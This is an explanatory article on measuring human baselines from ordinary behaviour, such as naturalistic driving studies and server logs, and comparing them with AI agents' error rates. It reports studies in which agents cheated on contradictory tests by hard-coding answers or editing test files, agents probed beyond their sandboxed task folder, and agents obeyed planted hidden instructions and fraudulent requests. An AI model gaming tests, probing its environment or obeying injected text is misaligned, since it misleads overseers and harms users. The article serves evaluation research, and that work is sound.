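# Human baselines from everyday behaviour for evaluating AI agents

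## What is a human baseline, and why take it from everyday behaviour?

A human baseline is a measured level of human behaviour or performance with which researchers compare an AI system. Claims that a model has reached "human level" at programming or law rest on such a baseline, usually taken from people who sat a test. Road safety researchers, by contrast, have spent decades recording how ordinary drivers behave in everyday traffic, including how often they crash per mile and how often they nearly crash, so driverless cars could be compared with an existing human record when they arrived. Few comparable records exist for evaluating AI systems that write code and do office work.

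Suppose a company hands its filing to such a system, and the system deletes the wrong files in 6 of 10,000 tasks. To judge whether that is worse than the staff who did the filing before, the company needs to know how many filing tasks the staff did and in how many of them they deleted the wrong files. A benchmark score can't replace those counts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score of 92% means that the system completed 92% of the tasks the benchmark's makers chose. The other 8% combines harmless failures with damaging ones, and a task can pass despite a wrong deletion if the scoring rule checks only the finished document. The company couldn't learn how often its staff deleted the wrong files in their everyday work from a human score on the same benchmark either, because that score covers only the benchmark's tasks.

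### The basic terms

The system in the example is an AI agent. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) uses that term for a language model that works through a task on its own, with tools that let it, for example, read files and run code.

Naturalistic data are records of people or systems doing their ordinary work, with no task set by the researcher. Last year's log from a company's file server is an example, but the results of a filing exam given to the company's clerks would not count.

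Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened: miles driven for a crash, filing tasks for a wrong deletion. The event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, here 6 / 10,000, or 0.0006 per task. (The choice of unit matters a good deal, since a rate per task and a rate per hour can rank the same two workers differently.)

The base rate is how common an event is in a population, before taking any test or alarm into account. If 1 in 1,000 filing tasks ends in a wrong deletion, a task picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in one, before we know whether monitoring software has flagged it.

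A surrogate measure is a frequent, observable event or quantity that researchers use to estimate the risk of a rare harmful one. Hard braking can serve as a surrogate for crashes. In an office, restoring a file from the recycle bin within an hour of deleting it might serve as a surrogate for permanent file loss, but researchers would first have to show that the two are correlated.

### Where human figures come from

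Human baselines for AI come from set tests, expert estimates or records of ordinary work. Most come from set tests, and their quality is uneven. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the literature on measurement to draw up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 baselines from AI evaluations. They judged most of the comparisons not very trustworthy. Many used too few people, and in many the humans and the models were in effect doing different tasks.

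*HumanVQA* (2026), a separate audit of how human baselines are reported, covers 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline. Among the 49 that had one, 47 gave a numeric score, but only one stated a time limit for its human participants and only one stated their screen resolution. People given ten seconds per picture will score differently from people given ten minutes, and readers of the other 48 reports cannot tell how long participants had. Poor reporting does not prove that the baseline itself was poor, but it prevents outsiders from checking.

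When people score poorly on a benchmark, the fault may lie more in the answer key than in their judgement. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of ten benchmarks of common sense and social reasoning and had 240 people rate the possible answers. On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the official label, and on more than a quarter of the items fewer than half did. The items concerned irony, morality and other people's beliefs, so the finding probably doesn't apply well to code, which can be tested by running it.

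The most elaborate human measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length of the task is then the geometric mean of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times, which damps the effect of one very slow run). On the AI side, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a suite of about 230 tasks, which each model attempts typically eight times, pass or fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

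P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still measures difficulty by the time humans take, and adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It reports that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long an agent spends on it or how often it makes mistakes.

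METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long, because its contractors start each task without knowing the project. It advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project (which of these people an agent should be compared with is a separate question). The times also exclude failed attempts. METR wanted to time successful runs, not measure how often people fail, and contractors commonly gave up on tasks that looked too long and pursued speed bonuses on other tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed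 by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The trend therefore looks much more reliable than the level of the horizons, but a comparison with humans depends on the level.

Human time also doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. It is therefore much easier for a model to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

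METR's work is suited to measuring what models can do, but not to answering the filing question. Eight attempts at each of 230 tasks make 1,840 runs. An agent that deletes the wrong files in 6 of 10,000 tasks would do so about once in those runs, and there is roughly a one in three chance that it would not do so at all. The filing agent avoids wrong deletions 99.94% of the time, but METR does not publish even a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, each with reliable human times. The human times also come only from successful attempts, so there is no human error rate to compare with the agent's.

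Hiring more test takers gets expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that a modest extension of METR's suite, with two people attempting each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time. Those 100 attempts could easily cost more than a million dollars.

When there is no human baseline, evaluators usually fall back on expert estimates. METR uses them for some tasks where it has no reliable human times, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that this happens more often for long tasks, which now separate the leading models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, accepts expert judgement in place of a human baseline if the report explains why a human comparison was inappropriate or infeasible and how the experts reached their view. For open-ended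 work, expert judgement may itself be the standard. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's employees, who scored them, considered none useful.

An estimate seems a weak basis for a human baseline when mistakes are rare. An office manager who is asked how often the clerks delete the wrong file might say "once a month or so". But managers remember the cases that caused trouble, and probably don't know how many tasks the clerks did in between.

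That leaves the records of ordinary work. The file server has already logged thousands of tasks at no extra cost, done by people who knew their folders, had deadlines and got interrupted. The log includes their mistakes, but like any record not designed for research, it has defects. It omits mistakes that no one noticed, and the tasks the staff used to do may differ from the ones the company now gives the agent. Transport research offers partial remedies for both problems, whereas a test taken by the wrong people on the wrong tasks can't be even partly corrected afterwards.

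There is some evidence that the setting makes a large difference to how well AI agents perform. OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, Newsroom America reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work and 41 for Google's, at 80% success. These ratios depend on converting scores from a general capability index into METR horizons, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their direction agrees with OpenAI's finding and with METR's observation that agents do worse on messier tasks. People may also perform differently in a test than in the office, but it is hard to guess whether they would do better or worse, because a clerk taking a test isn't interrupted by phone calls but also doesn't know the folders.

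### Why a stress-test rate is not a human prevalence

Much of the public evidence on misbehaving agents comes from stress tests, which researchers design to provoke failures. Ozer and colleagues ran a large one in October and November 2026. They gave 44 versions of six model families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, the same 20 small programming tasks under three conditions: no pressure, a message that earlier attempts had failed, and a threat of shutdown. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests, the fifth of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the specification asked for a function that recognises palindromes, but the fifth test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions counted a task as accepted only when all five tests passed, and they forbade the agent to change the test file. An agent could therefore pass all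 five tests only by violating the specification or changing the test file. The honest course was to write correct code, let the fifth test fail and tell the user why.

Agents cheated in 1,700 of 2,640 attempts (64.4%). They altered the test file in eight of those attempts and wrote code to satisfy the faulty test in the rest. Pressure made little difference to the cheating rate, which was 64.7% without any pressure and 61.4% under the shutdown threat. The rate varied much more by version, as four versions never cheated and five cheated every time.

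It is tempting to put 64.4% next to some figure for dishonesty among employees. The researchers warn against comparing it directly with the prevalence of offending in human populations, because they built the conflict into every task. A little algebra shows how much hangs on that. Let q be the share of ordinary tasks that contain such a conflict, and c the share of conflicts in which the agent cheats. If it cheats nowhere else, its rate in ordinary use is

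r = q × c

The stress test measures c, the rate of cheating when a conflict arises, whereas a human prevalence is an r, the overall rate. With c at 0.644, an agent that meets a conflict in 1 of 1,000 tasks would cheat in 6.4 of 10,000, and one that meets a conflict in 1 of 50 would cheat in 129 of 10,000. Both conflict rates (q) are invented, and the experiment doesn't show which is more realistic. The value of c may differ outside the laboratory, since newer versions may recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. The 64.4% also gives every version equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

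Laboratory studies can serve as stress tests for humans and, as Ozer and colleagues point out, cheating is common in them when participants have an obvious chance to cheat and run little risk. A fair comparison would give people the same 20 tasks and compare the values of c. The 44-version study has no human participants. Its strength is that it compares versions on identical tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of its attempts, and its successor in the sample, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 2%.

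### Comparison and acceptability

In the filing office example, suppose the server log records 9 wrong deletions in 12,000 staff tasks. That is a rate of 7.5 per 10,000 tasks, compared with 6 for the agent. If the tasks were alike, the log complete and the lost files about equally valuable, handing the work to the agent lowers the harm per task by a fifth, though with so few events, chance alone could explain the difference. The purpose of a human baseline is to judge whether replacing people raises or lowers harm.

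Total harm depends on the number of tasks as well as the harm per task. An agent is cheap to run, so the company may soon have it doing 60,000 tasks where the staff did 12,000. If its error rate stays the same, it would make 36 wrong deletions, compared with the staff's 9. Ozer and colleagues make the same point about model versions and suggest describing risk as a version's propensity multiplied by its deployment. A version that cheats in 90% of attempts but has few users may do less damage than one that cheats in 13% and has millions.

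The staff's rate of 7.5 in 10,000 does not determine whether the agent's 6 in 10,000 is acceptable. An archive that holds the only copy of each document might find both rates intolerable, while a firm with nightly backups might accept 20 in 10,000. What is acceptable depends on how bad a loss is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it and what the work is worth. The staff's rate may also be the result of years of neglect, which would make it a poor standard. A company can instead set a limit without a human figure, such as one wrong deletion in 100,000 tasks, and apply it to both the clerks and the agent. Both would fail that limit, even though the agent has a lower error rate than the clerks.

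## How do naturalistic studies in transport measure ordinary behaviour?

A naturalistic driving study puts cameras and sensors in ordinary cars and records people's driving for months, including any crashes. Police reports cover only reported crashes, and they rely on witnesses who may have forgotten what happened or have reason to hide it. Test tracks and simulators allow precise measurement, but people drive differently there. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes the first large naturalistic study, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran around Washington, DC. The second US Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) then paid for a much larger one. It recorded drivers at six sites from October 2010 to November 2013, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Naturalistic Driving Study*.

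### From recruitment to coded events

The 100-Car researchers recruited drivers through flyers and classified ads. The owners of 78 cars let them install the equipment for $125 a month and a bonus at the end, and another 22 drivers got to use a leased car. Because some drivers were replaced, the study had 109 main drivers, and 132 of their relatives and friends also drove the cars. The researchers took on more drivers under 25 and more high-mileage drivers than a representative sample would contain, because they wanted to record as many crashes as possible.

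Five cameras in each car filmed the driver's face and hands and the road on all sides. Radar units behind plastic number plates measured the distance to the vehicles ahead and behind, and other sensors recorded acceleration, speed and position. The drivers got no special instructions, and no experimenter rode along. Recording lasted 12 to 13 months per car and produced almost 43,000 hours of data in total.

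Nobody could code that much video by hand, so the researchers searched the sensor data for triggers, which are patterns that often accompany danger, such as braking at 0.76 g (about three quarters of the acceleration of a falling object). The software saved the 60 seconds before each trigger and the 30 seconds after it. Drivers could also press a button to flag an incident. For SHRP 2, Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, report that their team ran a dozen trigger algorithms on 5.5 million trip files. An algorithm for detecting sharp deceleration produced the highest share of genuine crashes and near-crashes.

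Trained analysts then watched the clips. In the 100-Car Study, an analyst could sort about 50 an hour into real conflicts and false alarms. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, even a tyre hitting a kerb. A near-crash was a situation in which someone had to brake or swerve almost as hard as the vehicle could to avoid a crash. For each real event, the analysts recorded what the driver was doing, how the driver reacted, and the road and weather conditions. The SHRP 2 analysts coded 75 variables for every crash and near-crash. The 100-Car team tried to identify near-crashes by a numerical rule alone but couldn't, because a car moves in almost the same way in many harmless situations.

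| | 100-Car Study | SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 241 | about 3,400 |
| Miles | about 2 million | 35 to 50 million |
| Crashes | 82 | 1,549 |
| Near-crashes | 761 | 2,705 |

Only 15 of the 82 crashes in the 100-Car Study were reported to the police, so a count from police records would have missed four out of five. The SHRP 2 mileage is a range because the published figures conflict. The US road safety agency NHTSA gives 35 million miles, and the Transportation Research Board gives about 50 million. The SHRP 2 crash rate is 44 per million miles using the lower figure and 31 using the higher one, compared with 41 in the 100-Car Study.

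### Why researchers also sample uneventful driving

Phones and other wireless devices played a part in more events in the 100-Car Study than any other distracting activity. That alone doesn't show that phones are dangerous, because if drivers hold a phone during a tenth of their uneventful driving, about a tenth of crashes should involve a phone even if phones are harmless. Dingus and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that they still needed data on how often drivers used the devices during uneventful driving.

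SHRP 2 measured ordinary driving with baselines, which are short clips chosen at random. Hankey and colleagues prepared 20,000 of them, with at least one from every driver and more from those who drove more. Analysts coded six seconds of each clip for the same activities they coded in crashes. For crashes, they coded the five seconds before the event that set off the crash and the one second after it.

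The comparison fits in a table with four cells. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, reconstructed the following counts for hand-held phone conversations in SHRP 2:

| | Driver talking on a hand-held phone | Driver doing nothing besides driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | a = 34 | b = 235 |
| Baseline clips | c = 626 | d = 9,420 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of talking before a crash by the odds of talking in ordinary driving:

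OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc = (34 × 9,420) / (235 × 626) ≈ 2.2

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that phone conversations are as common before crashes as at any other time. The 34 crashes alone are not enough to tell whether the ratio is above or below 1. If 1,400 baseline clips had shown people talking, instead of 626, the odds ratio would have been just under 1.

In many fields an odds ratio only approximates a ratio of risks, and the approximation is poor when the outcome is common. Random sampling of driving time avoids that problem. Suppose the analysts draw k clips per hour of driving, and the drivers spend T₁ hours talking on the phone and T₀ hours doing nothing besides driving. Then c is about kT₁ and d is about kT₀, and the formula becomes

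OR = (a/T₁) / (b/T₀)

The odds ratio is the crash rate while talking divided by the crash rate while just driving. The sampling rate k cancels out, so a modest number of randomly drawn clips can stand in for millions of hours of video. To calculate either crash rate on its own, researchers need to know how many hours drivers spent in that condition.

### From an odds ratio to a share of crashes

Dingus also led the best-known analysis of the SHRP 2 data, published in 2016. It covered 905 crashes with injury or property damage, enough to leave out near-crashes. For each behaviour, it compared the crashes with the baseline clips, using unimpaired drivers who were doing nothing but driving as the reference group. Driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction was present in almost 90% of the crashes. Driving well above the speed limit raised the risk of a crash about 13-fold, according to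 Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). Some behaviours commonly considered dangerous, such as putting on make-up while driving, hardly appeared in the crashes.

A large odds ratio does not make a behaviour a major cause of crashes, because the behaviour may be rare. Let p be the share of driving time during which drivers do it, and set the crash rate without it at 1. The average crash rate is then 1 + p(OR − 1), of which p(OR − 1) is the excess that the behaviour adds. The share of crashes attributable to it is therefore

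attributable share = p(OR − 1) / (1 + p(OR − 1))

Hand-held phone use has an odds ratio of 3.6 and a prevalence of 6.4%, so the excess is 0.064 × (3.6 − 1) = 0.166, and the attributable share is 0.166 / 1.166, or 14%. The table below applies the formula to several of the 2016 estimates, as NHTSA lists them.

| Behaviour | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share of ordinary driving | Attributable share of crashes |
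|---|---|---|---|
| Any hand-held phone use | 3.6 (2.9–4.5) | 6.4% | 14% |
| Dialling | 12.2 (5.6–26.4) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Texting | 6.1 (4.5–8.2) | 1.9% | 9% |
| Talking on a hand-held phone | 2.2 (1.6–3.1) | 3.2% | 4% |
| Reaching for an object other than a phone | 9.1 (6.5–12.6) | 1.1% | 8% |

Dialling has the highest odds ratio in the table but the smallest share of crashes. All the shares are probably somewhat too high, since the formula assumes that everyone not engaged in the behaviour drives as safely as the undistracted reference group. The shares also depend on the assumption that the behaviour causes the extra crashes, which an odds ratio cannot establish.

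### How the comparison group changes the answer

The 2016 analysis used a random sample of the whole group's driving as its comparison, which epidemiologists call a case-cohort design. The same sample serves for every behaviour and also shows how common each one is. The drawback is that it mixes different drivers and conditions. If reckless drivers phone more and also crash more for other reasons, the analysis will overstate the risk of phoning.

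A case-crossover design compares each crash with uneventful driving by the same person. NHTSA describes a 2018 study by Owens and colleagues that matched 566 SHRP 2 crashes to 1,749 stretches of normal driving by the same drivers at similar speeds, in similar weather and at similar times of day. The odds ratio for hand-held phone use was 1.8, half the earlier estimate, and for texting it was 2.5 instead of 6.1. With an odds ratio of 1.8, the attributable share for phones falls from 14% to about 5%. The lower estimate is probably closer to the effect of the phone itself, though its interval is wide (1.06 to 3.07) and the two analyses differed in other ways. Comparing drivers with themselves also can't remove differences between moments, since someone who phones only when running late may also drive faster on those trips.

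Young raises another objection, about the phone conversations in the table above. In 18 of the 34 crashes with a conversation, the driver was also doing something else, such as dialling or reaching, whereas the comparison group contained only drivers who were doing nothing else. Excluding additional activities from both groups leaves 16 crashes and 534 baseline clips with a conversation, and lowers the odds ratio from 2.2 to 1.2. Allowing them in both groups gives 1.3. With so few crashes, neither figure is distinguishable from 1. This suggests that much of the risk in the original estimate came from what drivers did besides talking. Some of those activities, such as dialling, are part of making a call, so phone use may still add to the risk.

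Earlier research on phone and texting bans also gives some reason for caution in interpreting the recordings. It found that the bans reduced phone use but not crashes, according to *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*, from the US road safety institute IIHS. If phones caused 14% of crashes, a ban that halved their use should prevent about 7% of crashes, unless drivers turned to other distractions instead.

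### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines can record ordinary work without cameras through a Line Operations Safety Audit, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on normal scheduled flights. The observer notes threats such as bad weather or a malfunction, the crew's errors, and how the crew deals with both. The airline promises not to use the notes against individual pilots. The psychologist Robert Helmreich described these audits in *On error management*, a 2000 article in the BMJ.

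An observer in the cockpit records crew errors that an accident investigator would never see because the flight ended safely. The observer also records the flights on which nothing goes wrong, so this kind of audit gives an error rate per flight directly, without triggers or odds ratios. Its main disadvantages are that an observer can watch only one flight at a time and that pilots can't forget a stranger in the cockpit as easily as drivers forget a camera.

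### Weaknesses of recorded behaviour

All the drivers in these studies volunteered. The 100-Car drivers also came from a single metropolitan area, and the researchers tried to avoid both very safe and very unsafe ones. Reweighting can correct for known differences between volunteers and other drivers, but not for unknown ones. Requiring consent also excludes some trips. SHRP 2 had to discard about 685,000 trip files, more than a tenth of those its analysts reviewed, because the driver was unknown and had probably not consented. People who borrow a car may well drive it differently from its owner.

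Drivers may behave better when they know they are being filmed. Dingus and colleagues think this effect disappeared within about the first hour, and their recordings do contain severe drowsiness, aggressive driving and traffic violations. This is fairly persuasive evidence that people stop adjusting their behaviour for the camera. However, the researchers could compare the first hours only with later hours in front of the same cameras, so they would have missed a small lasting effect. The choice of car also seems to have mattered, because drivers who switched from their own car to a leased one had more events per mile in the leased one.

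Triggers miss some events. A driver who never notices a danger doesn't brake, so a braking trigger won't find the incident. In the 100-Car Study, the radar sometimes lost the car in front during a lane change, and 13 of the 82 crashes lacked complete data, in some cases because the computer was still starting up. The study recorded about 380 near-crashes per million miles, while SHRP 2 recorded no more than 77, although the crash rates were similar. It seems unlikely that the SHRP 2 drivers got into a fifth as many dangerous situations and still crashed about as often. The drivers and roads differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the triggers and from the analysts' thresholds for counting an event as a near-crash.

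Analysts also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier coding. Hankey and colleagues trained and tested their analysts and checked their work against an expert's, which measures the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Young explains that the SHRP 2 cars recorded no sound, so analysts couldn't tell a hands-free call from a driver singing alone and put both in one category. If analysts overlook phones equally often in crashes and in baseline clips, the odds ratio moves towards 1. If they examine the crashes more closely, it rises, and an apparent danger may partly result from the closer examination.

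### A cohort of AI agents

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, apply a similar approach to AI agents. They base their study on medical cohort studies, in which researchers follow a defined group of people, record voluntary behaviour such as smoking, and see who falls ill. They enrolled 200 agents built on nine language models from five developers, with the number of agents per developer roughly proportional to that developer's share of use. Every agent did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, for a total of 3,600 tasks, and kept a notebook from one task to the next.

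The researchers set the tasks but let the agents choose how to carry them out. Each task folder held some files that the agent did not need. The agent knew which files belonged to the task and was not told to open the others or to leave them alone. Jiang and Colditz call opening an unneeded file "curiosity" and going beyond the task folder "probing". Probing ranges from listing another directory to attempting something that the environment blocks.

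Agents opened unneeded files in 834 tasks (23%) and went beyond the folder in 641 (18%). After adjusting for the underlying model, the task and how far into the task the agent was, an agent that had already opened an unneeded file had 1.96 times the odds of going beyond the folder later in the same task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if the link is causal, stopping agents from opening unneeded files would prevent a quarter of the probing beyond the folder (interval 5% to 38%). As with phones, the link may not be causal. Some feature of an agent's notes or its approach to a task could lead it both to open unneeded files and to go beyond the folder, in which case locking the files would achieve little.

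Measurement is easier here than on the road. The logs contain every command, so the researchers needed no triggers and could score all 3,600 tasks with fixed rules. A separate language model agreed with the rules on more than 98% of tasks for both behaviours, and a human reviewer agreed on all 50 tasks in a random sample.

Agents varied widely around the average of 18%. Only 72 of the 200 ever went beyond the folder, and they did so in about nine of their 18 tasks each, so a sample with a different mix of models might give quite a different rate. Probing beyond the folder also didn't decline with experience. Its rate stayed between 17% and 19% throughout, while the rate of opening unneeded files fell from 32% in the first six tasks to 19% in the later twelve.

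A second cohort of 106 agents was used to test whether checking the data before choosing a method is associated with fewer mistakes. The agents gave a wrong or missing answer in 30% of 2,120 tasks. Those that had checked more often in earlier tasks were somewhat less likely to make a mistake on the next one, with an odds ratio of 0.82 for each standard deviation of checking. When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs, so a single run per model would be a poor guide to its reliability.

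These data are not fully naturalistic, because the agents worked on set tasks in a standard sandbox (an isolated computer environment) rather than for real users. The study was not a stress test either, unlike the experiment with contradictory programming tasks, in which an agent could pass only by cheating. But the researchers did give the agents spare files, which an agent in an office might meet more or less often. Jiang and Colditz say that their findings do not show how deployed agents behave. The study also has no human group. An analyst with the same folder might well open a spare spreadsheet or look in the directory above, but nobody has counted how often. Without that count, we cannot tell whether 23% and 18% are high or low by human standards.

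## What should events be counted against?

The missing human figure is a rate, so it requires both a count of how often human analysts open a spare spreadsheet and a measure of exposure to use as the denominator. Fifty opened spreadsheets may be many or few, depending on how many tasks the analysts did and how often the folder contained a spare spreadsheet. The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison, as these invented figures for wrong deletions show.

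| | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions | 12 | 3 |
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Tasks | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong deletions per million actions | 12 | 75 |
| Wrong deletions per 10,000 tasks | 6 | 3 |

The raw counts make the agent look four times as bad as the staff, but it did twice as many tasks. Per action, it is about six times better than the staff. Per task, it is twice as bad. Both rates are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

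rate per task = rate per action × actions per task

The agent takes 50 actions per task and the staff take 4. The staff's event rate per action is 6.25 times the agent's, but the agent takes 12.5 times as many actions, so its event rate per task is twice theirs.

A company that is deciding who should do its filing hands over tasks, so it should go by the rate per task. The rate per action also has a defect of its own, because the agent can lower it by doing more harmless things. If it listed the folder's contents before every step, it would double its actions and halve its rate per action, and the same 12 files would still be gone. A good denominator shouldn't depend on the habits of whoever is under evaluation. (The counts are also small. If the agent and the staff had the same true rate per task, chance would still give the agent 12 or more of the 15 wrong deletions about one time in five.)

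### Miles, hours, trips and encounters

Road researchers have to make the same choice. Suppose a delivery firm runs some vans on motorways and others in a city, with these invented records:

| | Motorway vans | City vans |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 40 | 20 |
| Per million miles | 20 (2,000,000 miles) | 40 (500,000 miles) |
| Per 10,000 hours | 10 (40,000 hours) | 8 (25,000 hours) |
| Per 10,000 trips | 8 (50,000 trips) | 2 (100,000 trips) |

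The city vans crash twice as often per mile, but the motorway vans crash more often per hour and four times as often per trip. Someone estimating how many crashes to expect when moving goods a given distance needs the rate per mile. A driver needs the rate per hour to judge how dangerous a working day is, and the rate per trip to decide whether to set out at all.

None of these rates shows who drives better, since a city van passes many more junctions and pedestrians per mile. To compare drivers, researchers would divide the crashes in one kind of encounter, such as turns across oncoming traffic, by the number of those encounters. Counting encounters requires cameras or other sensors, whereas every van has an odometer to record miles. A crash rate per turn also doesn't reflect the caution of a driver who takes a longer route to avoid a difficult turn.

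Dividing by exposure puts unequal amounts of driving on the same footing only if risk rises in proportion to exposure, and often it doesn't. Suppose every trip carries a fixed risk f from pulling out and parking, plus a risk m for each mile. On a trip of d miles, the risk per mile is

(f + m × d) / d = f/d + m

The crash rate per mile falls as trips get longer, even with the same driver and van. People who make only short trips can therefore have a high crash rate per mile without being worse drivers. Traffic volume can distort rates too. Engineers often model the expected crashes on a stretch of road as a × V^b, where V is the volume of traffic and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is 0.8, doubling the traffic multiplies the crashes by 1.74, so the crash rate per vehicle falls by 13% even if nobody drives better.

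Agents' risks need not be proportional to their exposure either. The agents that Jiang and Colditz followed, for example, opened unneeded files less often in later tasks. Mistakes can also come in clusters. An agent that misunderstands a naming rule may repeat the mistake in every folder it handles that night, making hundreds of wrong deletions. Comparing the agent and the staff over similar amounts of work is safer than extrapolating a rate from a short trial to a year of heavy use.

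### Which denominators work for both agents and people?

An office agent's events could be counted against at least five units. The first is the tool call, a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

| Denominator | Can we count it for the agent? | Can we count it for staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Yes, from logs | Only partly, since servers record file operations but not most clicks |
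| Sessions | Yes, if one product handles the whole session | From log-in to log-out, which may be a whole day |
| Tasks | Yes, if each request has a ticket | Yes, in the same way |
| Hours of equivalent human work | Only by estimating how long a person would have taken | Yes, from timesheets or time stamps |
| Opportunities to do the harmful thing | Yes, if the logs include what the agent read | Partly, since a mail server records that someone opened a message but not that they read it |

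Tool calls and sessions are poor units for comparing agents with people. One command can delete a thousand files that a clerk would drag to the bin in several batches, and an agent's session may last a minute while a clerk's lasts all day.

Tasks are the best starting point, but they vary greatly in size. The simulated office and household tasks in Lia and Dipta's *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) took between 7 and 649 calls, with a median of 27. If the agent gets the larger tasks, a per-task comparison will be unfair to it.

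Counting events per hour of equivalent human work adjusts for differences in task size. Suppose the staff make 3 wrong deletions in 10,000 tasks that take 15 minutes each. That is 2,500 hours of work, so their rate is 1.2 per 1,000 hours. Suppose the agent makes 12 wrong deletions in 20,000 tasks. If those tasks would also have taken the staff 15 minutes each, the agent's rate is 2.4 per 1,000 hours. If they would have taken 45 minutes each, its rate is 0.8, and it does better than the staff. The two rates are equal at 30 minutes per task, so a moderate error in the estimated human times could change which one does better.

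The agent's own running time can't replace these estimates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work by Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was about 42 minutes. METR's time horizon, which reflects the difficulty of the tasks, was nearly five hours for a Claude model of the time.

The same study counted tool calls where no other unit was available. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' software uses to access its models, and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

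The 0.8% measures how often a mistake would have been impossible to undo. It is not a rate of harm, since users presumably wanted most of those emails sent. Longer tasks are more likely to include an irreversible call. If these calls were spread evenly, about 3% of tasks with 4 calls would contain at least one, compared with 33% of tasks with 50 calls.

Anthropic sampled single calls because it has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, and it acknowledges that this over-represents work with long chains of calls. For example, if people supervise 900 tasks with 2 calls each, and another 100 tasks with 200 calls each run unsupervised, people supervise 90% of the tasks but only 8% of the calls (1,800 of 21,800). Weighting each call by one over the number of calls in its task would correct this, but Anthropic would need to know which calls belong to the same task.

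In the real data, the share of tasks with a human in the loop is probably higher than 73%. Claude found human involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones, which presumably involve more calls. But manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

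### Counting only the cases with an opportunity

An agent can't obey a fraudulent email that it never opens, so when Lia and Dipta planted hazards in the simulated apps of their 618 tasks, they recorded whether the text of each hazard reached the agent in each run. One hazard was a message from an acquaintance asking for a change to the user's task, such as a different password from the one the user had picked. Another was an instruction hidden in a record, and a third was a request to change something in an app that the task didn't require. The table gives averages over 16 models for runs that contained all the hazards at once.

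| Hazard | Agent read it | Failure rate, all runs | Failure rate, runs where the agent read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance asks for a change to the task | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| Instruction hidden in a record | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Request for a change in another app | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |

Dropping the unread cases nearly doubles the failure rate for hidden instructions. (The researchers also planted an ambiguous error message, but it came in reply to the agent's own call and so reached the agent every time.) The rates are related by

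F = e × c + (1 − e) × u

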